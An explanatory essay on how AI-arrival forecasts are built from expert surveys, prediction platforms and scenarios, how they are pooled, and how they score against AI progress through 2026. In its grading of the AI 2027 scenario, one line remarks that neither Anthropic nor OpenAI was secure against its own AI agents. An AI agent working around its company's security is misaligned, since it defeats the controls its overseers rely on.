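A split lognormal, with one σ below the median and another above it, is a simple repair for a forecast that fails. Each σ is the natural logarithm of the ratio in the table, divided by 1.2816. For Lifland, σ is 1.10 before January 2030 and 2.00 after it. The chance of arrival within t months is then Φ(ln(t/41)/σ), using whichever σ applies. This gives 21% by January 2028 and 75% by January 2040, and the curve matches all three of his percentiles. The density drops suddenly by 45% at the median, so the curve is suitable for calculating the probability of arrival by a given date but not for finding the most likely year.

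These forecasts are useful for practising the test, but two of them are out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That milestone comes after Automated Coder, so Halstead's median of January 2029 and Lifland's of January 2030 no longer represent their views.

### How the AI Impacts surveys turn answers into curves

The largest source of expert forecasts is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Each respondent's answers give three points on a curve of probability against time. Half gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within each of three fixed periods, which for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 10, 20 and 40 years.

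The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. They averaged the fitted probabilities for each year across all respondents to get the aggregate forecast. Respondents entered their numbers in text boxes and never saw the fitted curves.

Tom Adamczewski examined these choices in his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts. He first objected that a gamma distribution has two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. For the hypothetical forecaster in these examples, whose percentiles are 2, 8 and 32 years, a gamma through the first two points gives about a 98% chance of arrival within 32 years, when the forecaster meant 90%.

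The fitting rule could make this much worse. The analysts chose the gamma distribution that minimised the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. When no gamma fit all three points, the fitted curve often matched two and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

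Squared error treats a change from 90% to 99.98% as no worse than one from 50% to 60%, because both are about ten percentage points. But the first change raises the odds from 9:1 to roughly 7,000:1, while the second raises them only from 1:1 to 1.5:1. Adamczewski recommends log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, log loss is −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], which is lowest when q equals p. Under log loss, the first change adds a penalty about 27 times as large as the second.

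Adamczewski judged that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses he examined. He refitted the data with log loss, with Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, and with flexible curves that pass through every point, but none of these changes had much effect on the aggregate. He developed the flexible curves and offers them in his own software, so he had no obvious reason to play down their importance.

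He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, although most of the original fits were acceptable. It is probably partly due to averaging. If 15% of the curves were wrong by ten points in the same direction, the average would move by only 1.5 points. The choice of distribution family can therefore badly misrepresent one person's late tail and still leave the group's curve almost unchanged.

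### Combining several people's forecasts

The method of averaging has a much larger effect. Three common methods work on the probabilities that people give for the same date:

- The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people.
- The median takes the middle probability.
- The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n people, and converts the result back to a probability.

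Suppose three people give a 2%, 30% and 80% chance of transformative AI by 2035. The mean is 37% and the median is 30%. The odds are 0.020, 0.429 and 4, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.327, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. If the lowest forecast falls from 2% to 0.1%, the median stays the same and the mean hardly changes, but the probability from the geometric mean of odds falls to 11%.

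That sensitivity is desirable if the sceptic has good reasons for saying 0.1%, but dangerous if the sceptic is overconfident. It also makes the method unworkable on the survey data, because a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, and a 0% and a 100% together make it undefined. At least half of the respondents asked about full automation of labor in the fixed-years format gave it a 0% chance within ten years.

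Analysts can avoid this by capping extreme answers, but the cap largely determines the result. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean when he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%. He considered this cap extreme because the survey had asked for dates with a 10% and a 90% chance.

#### Why averaging probabilities widens the tails

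The methods also differ when we average whole curves. Suppose three forecasters give lognormal distributions with a σ of 0.7 and medians of 4, 8 and 16 years.

| Pooling method | Chance within 2 years | Median (years) | 80% interval (years) | Chance beyond 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 6.2% | 8 | 2.5 to 26 | 7.2% |
| Median of probabilities | 2.4% | 8 | 3.3 to 20 | 3.0% |
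| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 8 | 3.5 to 18 | 2.3% |

All three methods give the same median date, but the mean makes both very early and very late arrival more than twice as likely as the others do. The mean is an equal-weight mixture of the forecasts, so most of its early tail comes from the most optimistic forecaster and most of its late tail from the most pessimistic. The mixture's variance of ln T is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance between their means. Here that is 0.49 + 0.32 = 0.81, so disagreement raises the standard deviation of ln T from 0.7 to 0.9.

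The mixture's extra width is appropriate if one of the forecasters is roughly right and nobody knows which. Ord takes this view in the Forethought essay. He suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. If each forecaster instead has a different piece of the evidence, their combined knowledge could justify a narrower curve than the mixture.

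A fourth option is to average the years at which people reach a given probability. A few enormous answers can distort an arithmetic mean. When respondents were asked how many years it would take for full automation of labor to become 50% likely, the median answer was 70 and the mean was 784,000. The median is not distorted in this way, and it gives the same curve whether analysts apply it to years or to probabilities. Adamczewski chose it mainly for that convenience and said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

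#### What pooling does to the survey results

In every case that Adamczewski plotted, switching from the mean to the median lowered the early probabilities, raised the late ones and narrowed the distribution. The effect was strongest for full automation of labor. For 2080 and 2100, the respondents' probabilities formed two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. The mean of such answers can be close to 50% even though hardly anyone gave that figure.

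The geometric-mean test shows the effect of pooling in the HLMI data. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The geometric mean of 5 and 50 is 16, below the 50% answer of 20, so this typical response has a thinner late tail than a lognormal. The published aggregate reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, which are 8, 24 and 87 years from 2023. The geometric mean of 8 and 87 is 26, above the median of 24, so the aggregate has a slightly heavier late tail than a lognormal over this range, even though the analysts built it entirely from light-tailed gamma curves.

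Published plots can also make experts seem to agree more than they do. The shaded band around the aggregate in the AI Impacts papers is a 95% confidence interval for the mean curve. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because opinions converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. He prefers to show the middle half of responses. For his combined milestone of automating all tasks or occupations, that range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

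### How much the wording changes the date

Experts give very different dates for the same event depending on how they are asked. Grace and colleagues found that people who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 34 years. Because the question format was assigned at random, the gap reflects the format rather than differences between the respondents. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

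Adamczewski's example of automating retail sales shows how large the effect of question format is for individuals. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043. In the other format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

The wording of the milestone matters even more. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047, but among the 774 people who answered about full automation of labor (FAOL), it did not reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do any occupation made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues note that HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already happened or is close.

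They suggest several possible explanations:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume no major disruption to science.
- The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go.
- People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
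- Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contains the last mistake. It describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the wording that respondents saw.

Citing only one of the two dates can make the experts look decades more optimistic or pessimistic. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the dates; six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

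He therefore combined the two questions with equal weight. Using median pooling and his flexible curves, he estimated a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one for HLMI alone, but the 80% date is seven years earlier. Adding the FAOL answers could only have made the dates later, so the earlier 80% date must be due to median pooling.

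Combining the HLMI and FAOL questions gives a convenient single curve, but it assumes that both groups were forecasting the same event, and the FAOL group may have been forecasting adoption instead. A forecaster interested in technical capability would do better to use the HLMI curve and treat its gap from the FAOL curve as a warning that the answers may be unstable.

### Objections to the surveys and the replies

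In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), Grace answers one of the most common criticisms of the survey, that too few people replied. The organisers tried to reach every author they could from six leading AI publication venues, and about 15% took part. Grace compares this with an earlier analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.

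A low response rate biases the forecast only if the people who reply hold different views from the rest. Researchers worried about advanced AI might be more likely to take part and might also expect it sooner. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for participation. It decided to pay everyone after a pilot that compared response rates with and without payment.

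Grace adds that only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, which limits the possible bias. Even if all of them had put a 100% chance on HLMI by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability only from 50% to 44%.

The clearest measured bias instead makes the survey's date too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If they were half of everyone contacted, restoring them to their full share would move the date about a year earlier, which is small compared with the effects of question wording.

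Another criticism is that AI researchers have no sound basis for such forecasts. Grace largely accepts this. She writes that experts' answers vary with the wording of the question, and that they differ so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She defends the surveys because policy already depends on guesses about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but modellers shouldn't treat 2047 as a measurement that their models have to match.

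Pooling forecasts may also hide a split among AI researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. An aggregate curve depends on how many people from each group are in the sample, and a survey of conference authors isn't designed to balance the two groups.

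### More recent panels

The 2023 answers are now three years old. Grace led another survey in 2024, but its results were not yet available when she wrote the FAQ. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced the AGI forecast described earlier, with an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and a conditional median of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

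The experts' conditional 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 13, 24 and 39 years from 2026. If the distribution were lognormal, its median would equal the geometric mean of 13 and 39, which is 22.5. The experts' median is higher, so the late side of their distribution appears a little thinner than a lognormal's. But these percentiles exclude cases in which agreement comes after 2100 or never. The table compares the overall probabilities, which allow for those cases, with a lognormal fitted to those probabilities.

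| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, combined answers | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Lognormal, median 31 years, σ 1.03 | 20% | 40% | 59% | 80% |

A single lognormal with a median in 2057 fits all four points if we treat the 20% left over in 2100 entirely as later arrival. The overall chances are only approximate because the person who gave the median probability may not be the person who gave the median date.

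The panel's forecast is far later than the one Lifland and colleagues gave in November, which put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Differences in definition explain some of the gap. LEAP's definition of AGI includes conditions on availability and cost, and requires most of the panel to be convinced. But its ability standard is lower, since the system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional rather than the top experts. The November forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown and draws on six more months of evidence. Even so, the lognormal above would give well under a 1% chance before 2028, although this figure comes from the fitted curve because the panel stated nothing earlier than its 2039 quartile. Most of the gap is therefore probably real disagreement about the pace of progress.

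The panel's forecast of AI's effect on society looks less cautious than its AGI forecast. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, experts on average gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture by 2040, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together that is 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The two figures can be consistent, because AI could transform society before it outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation. Also, the 35% is a mean, which a minority of high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians.

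Superforecasters used to expect slower progress than AI specialists. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the growth rates they forecast put transformative AI 13 years later than the experts' did. By 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median forecast. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that both groups had been too cautious about the past 18 months of progress.

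LEAP's design has also drawn criticism. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as probabilities, so an average prediction that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" became a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that exactly 23% will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that a majority will. titotal published an analysis of the error, and the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

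Another objection was that respondents had no option slower than the "slow" scenario, which already included impressive abilities such as handling half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. A co-author of the report replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" included anything slower. The answers can therefore be used as a rough ranking, but not as the early part of a distribution. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the first problem because it asks directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

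### How Metaculus represents a date

Metaculus users specify a whole distribution instead of stating three points. They use sliders to set the centre and width of a bell-shaped logistic distribution, and can mix several of these with different weights. If the question has a logarithmic time axis, each component is a log-logistic distribution in ordinary years. Users see the resulting percentiles as they work so, unlike survey respondents, they can correct a tail they don't believe in.

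Each question covers a limited range of dates. If the upper end is open, users can put some probability beyond it, and that probability usually covers both very late arrival and no arrival at all. A median inside the range is safe to quote but a mean isn't, as with any forecast that includes some probability of transformative AI never arriving.

The site's community forecast for a date is an average of its users' latest curves, with more weight on recent ones. It therefore has the wide tails of a mixture, and can have two peaks if users split into camps. In March 2026, Ord described the community's AGI forecast as very broad, with the same early peak and long late tail as the individual forecasts in his essay. He also reproduced a graph from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in which the average forecast wait fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The passage of time accounts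 for at most five years of that fall, so almost all of it came from new evidence, new users or changes of mind.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models in the 2030s as of early 2026. The 2023 survey's HLMI median is about one decade later, and the LEAP median is about two decades later. Because the thresholds differ, the order of these dates is more reliable than the gaps between them.

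### Giving other forecasts some weight

A forecaster whose distribution differs greatly from an expert forecast can account for the disagreement explicitly by mixing the two. For example, a forecaster whose lognormal starts in January 2027, with a median of 8 years and a σ of 1.08, might give 25% weight to the LEAP curve, treating the two milestones as close enough to combine.

| | Own forecast | LEAP curve | 75/25 mixture |
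|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2039 | 67% | 20% | 55% |
| Median | January 2035 | 2057 | About the end of 2037 |
| Chance after 2099 | 2% | 20% | 6.5% |

The median moves by about three years, while the chance of no arrival this century more than triples. Even a modest weight on slower forecasters can therefore account for most of the late tail. In this example, they contribute 5 of the 6.5 percentage points after 2099, so the choice of weight affects the tail more than the choice between a lognormal and a log-logistic for the forecaster's own curve.

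## Scoring forecasts against what has happened

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can give a forecast of its date a final score. But each year without it favours some forecasts slightly over others, and many forecasters also predicted smaller milestones that AI has since reached or missed.

### What a year without arrival can test

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so a forecaster who gave the outcome a 25% probability scores −2 bits, and one who gave it 50% scores −1. Scores nearer zero are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

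Statisticians call a wait censored when they know only that it has lasted at least a certain time. After s years without arrival, a forecast's score is log₂ P(T > s), the logarithm of the probability it assigned to later dates. The table gives the scores, in bits, of two lognormal forecasts with a σ of 1.

| What happens | Median of 4 years | Median of 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival within 2 years | −0.40 | −0.03 |
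| No arrival within 4 years | −1.00 | −0.12 |
| No arrival within 8 years | −2.03 | −0.40 |
| Arrival during the third year | −2.81 | −5.14 |

Someone who initially trusted the two forecasts equally should favour the later one by 1.8 to 1 if transformative AI has not arrived after four years. If it arrived in the third year, they should favour the earlier one by 5 to 1.

Non-arrival can never count against the forecast with the later arrival date. Someone who says that transformative AI will never arrive gets a perfect score of zero every year until it arrives, when the score falls to minus infinity. Scoring forecasters on non-arrival alone therefore ranks them by how little probability they put on the early years.

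Scoring forecasts on non-arrival also leaves their late tails untested. The six curves fitted earlier to the same two percentiles have 90th percentiles ranging from 19 to 70 years, yet their scores would differ by only about 0.1 bits after five years without arrival.

### Coverage and the continuous ranked probability score

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals. If only five of ten outcomes fall inside someone's 80% intervals, that person was probably overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do so badly only 3% of the time if the outcomes were independent. Coverage doesn't penalise wide intervals, so a forecaster could do well by giving every milestone an interval of one day to a thousand years.

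The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises both vagueness and error. For a forecast with CDF F and an arrival after y years, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

where 1[t ≥ y] is 0 before arrival and 1 afterwards. The result is in years, and lower is better. If AI arrives after 4 years, a forecast spread evenly over the next 8 years scores 0.67 years, while a bare prediction of 5 years scores 1 year.

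Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for a near miss. If a forecaster was certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2030 and it arrived in 2031, the forecast would have a CRPS of one year but a log score of minus infinity.

The CRPS grows without limit when a forecast includes a chance that AI never arrives. If that chance is 10%, the CDF stays at or below 90%, so every year after arrival adds at least 0.1², or 0.01, to the score. The scorer can avoid this by stopping the integral at a fixed date, such as 2100. If AI has not arrived yet, the scorer has to stop at the present. After five years without arrival, the lognormal with a median of 8 years and a σ of 1.08 would score 0.16 years.

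### Using smaller milestones fairly

Milestones that come before transformative AI offer more evidence, but scoring only the ones AI has reached makes even accurate forecasts look too late. Suppose 100 milestones each have an exponentially distributed wait with a median of eight years, and a forecaster predicts exactly that. After two years AI will have reached about 16 of them, all earlier than the forecast median. A fair test also includes the other 84 as censored observations, meaning that their waits are known only to be longer than two years. Questions about a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, avoid the problem because they all resolve on that date however fast progress is.

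Milestones also tend to arrive together, because one improvement in training can raise scores on many tests. The formula used earlier for Kokotajlo's three anchors becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n milestones. With a ρ of 0.7, ten benchmarks count as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise the total above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved out of 172 in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Four of the 38 were about AI ability, and the table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what AI achieved.

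| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' average log score is −2.2 bits and the superforecasters' is −3.7. If the four outcomes were independent, these scores would favour the experts by 65 to 1. If the outcomes are effectively one outcome measured four times, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. In either case, both groups underestimated AI progress.

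Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but it removed only 0.01 million. The superforecasters' caution about AI therefore wasn't part of a general pessimism about technology.

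Individual participants did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, and their median forecast did not clearly beat it either. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions also did not correlate with their views about existential risk by 2100. A good record on the questions resolved so far is therefore weak evidence for a person's long-run forecast.

One remaining question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will score 3.2 bits better if he does, and the superforecasters 0.12 bits better if he doesn't.

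### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most worked in or studied AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
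| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

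The benchmark forecasts erred in both directions, with larger errors where they predicted too little progress. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, partly because the forecast used an outdated starting figure. The three companies' revenue was already around $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew 4.8 times from the corrected figure.

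Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if they disagree about what benchmarks measure.

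In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that anything they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
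| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success (most panellists) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most panellists) | 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

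Todd made his forecasts in August 2025 as a member of LEAP. His 32% for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% that the survey's respondents had correctly predicted for the end of 2025, although he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The faster trend since 2024 continued, but Todd says he had been unsure that it would, so he often chose a number halfway between it and the older, slower trend.

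Three of Todd's panel forecasts fell inside his intervals and two did not. If these were 80% intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of five inside about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is unremarkable. The size of the two misses is more informative, and in both cases he expected slower progress than occurred. He thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue. His median for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, though he still counts this forecast as within his interval.

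### Scoring forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median forecast was about 2054, according to Todd. AI reached that level within two years. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI's AI agents produced in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

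The wait until that proof was about a fifteenth of the median forecast. The median alone doesn't determine a log score, which also depends on how wide the forecast was. A lognormal with a median of 30 years gives a 0.6% chance of arrival by November 2026 if σ is 1.08, for a score of −7.5 bits, and a 3.3% chance if σ is 1.5, for a score of −4.9 bits. Both scores are bad, but the wider forecast gave arrival by that date six times the probability.

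Other forecasters did state probabilities. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or give substantial help in solving one, by 2040, which scores −0.7 bits. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores −3.8 bits. The experts' score is better largely because their deadline was 12 or 13 years later. At a constant hazard, their 60% would imply only about an 8% chance by November 2026, which would score −3.6 bits. A good score on a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline can therefore hide a large error about timing.

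Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) comes closer to a full distribution. Its 17 forecasters together gave a 26.5% chance before 2030, with a median of December 2035 and an upper quartile of August 2045. A solution before 2030 would score −1.9 bits. But the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof may fail the first condition because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. Scorers have to apply the terms forecasters saw, even when the event everyone had in mind has clearly happened.

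Few people foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting this in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared specific predictions from the group's own *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened, and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, events take 1/0.65 times as long as in the scenario. An event set for the end of 2027, about 33 months after the scenario was published, would come after about 51 months, in mid-2029.

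That grade depended on the averaging method. Averaging all 15 quantitative predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The graders preferred to average by category because they considered computing power less central than other areas to tracking the pace of AI progress.

Second Thoughts objected that even 65% was too high, because it mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since passed the prediction and was a good indicator of AI's practical value. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

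In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. Part of the rise may therefore come from the change in what they graded. They and the earlier grading also recorded several misses:

- In the scenario, China's government had merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power by mid-2026. The authors saw no sign of this.
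- The leading company was supposed to be secure against criminal hackers and insiders. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI met that standard, since neither was secure against its own AI agents.
- They called public salience, the attention Americans pay to AI, their biggest error. The survey they used showed no increase, and Epoch AI's respondents had overestimated the same kind of measure.
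- They expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the real gap at the end of 2025 was two months at most.
- They predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

The AI 2027 scenario was faster than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts, so a pace below 100% does not mean that those forecasts were too early. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and readers could treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. The scenario reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median at the time was 2030, which implies a pace of less than 40%. Actual progress, at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, was much faster than his median implied.

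Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. The swing from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year partly reflects real progress, but this milestone is too hard to measure to be a good test of a forecast.

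### Predictions that came too early

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, but AI also has a long history of predictions that were too early. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected a summer's work to bring major advances in machine intelligence. Moravec's first date for human-level AI, 2010, passed without it. Between 2017 and 2022, companies repeatedly promised fully self-driving cars much sooner than they could deliver them.

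AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. One of these came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were wrong: that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents.

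That sample is too small and selective to estimate how often AI predictions fail. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing claims, and bold claims with short deadlines fail first. Marking predictions as "missed" also puts one that comes true a year late in the same category as one that is still false decades later, whereas the CRPS would distinguish them.

More systematic studies have found smaller errors, or errors in the other direction. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers on 32 milestones. It judged their forecasts "just right" overall, though AI still couldn't fold laundry or play Angry Birds as well as people. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

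Many of the predictions that came too early were about AI replacing people in whole jobs, often jobs with physical work or serious consequences for mistakes. The worst recent underestimates of AI progress were about tests with clear right answers. Someone forecasting transformative AI can't correct for the underestimates of the past two years by simply moving every date earlier, because transformative AI may have more in common with the milestones that were predicted too early.

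### The revision test

We can also test a forecast against its own earlier versions. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2035 but expects next year's evidence to raise it to 60% on average, the forecast should already be 60%. A sound forecaster therefore expects revisions to the probability of arrival by a fixed date to average zero. A long run of large revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster has been reacting too little to each piece of evidence.

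The rule that revisions should average zero applies to probabilities for fixed dates. It does not apply to medians, which move later whenever time passes without arrival, even if the forecast is sound. It also doesn't require equal numbers of upward and downward revisions. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving this year and a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. There is a 90% chance that the year passes without arrival and the 2035 probability falls to 44%, and a 10% chance that AI arrives and the probability rises to 100%. The average revision is zero, although most revisions are small falls.

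The same reasoning limits how often large revisions should occur. If a sound forecaster gives an event a probability p, the chance that they will ever raise it to a higher value q is at most p/q. A forecast that starts at 10% should reach 50% at most one time in five.

Ord's Forethought essay records that the average Metaculus wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If we treat these waits as medians and assume a σ of 1.08, the early forecast gave a 7% chance of arrival within ten years. Five years later, the chance of arrival by that same date was 50%. By the limit above, a sound forecaster who starts at 7% would reach 50% at most 14% of the time. With a σ of 1.5, the starting chance is 14% and the limit is 28%.

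The fall is thus moderate evidence that the early forecasts were too late or too narrow, though one surprising technology or a change in the site's users could also have caused it. The test doesn't show whether the current forecast is still too late or is now too early. Anyone who is confident that the dates will keep moving earlier has reason to move their own forecast earlier now.

The AI Futures forecasters lengthened their timelines during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for Automated Coder and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. They moved slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. Ord notes that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has shifted later while Ege Erdil's has shifted earlier, so sceptics are not the only ones who have revised their forecasts.

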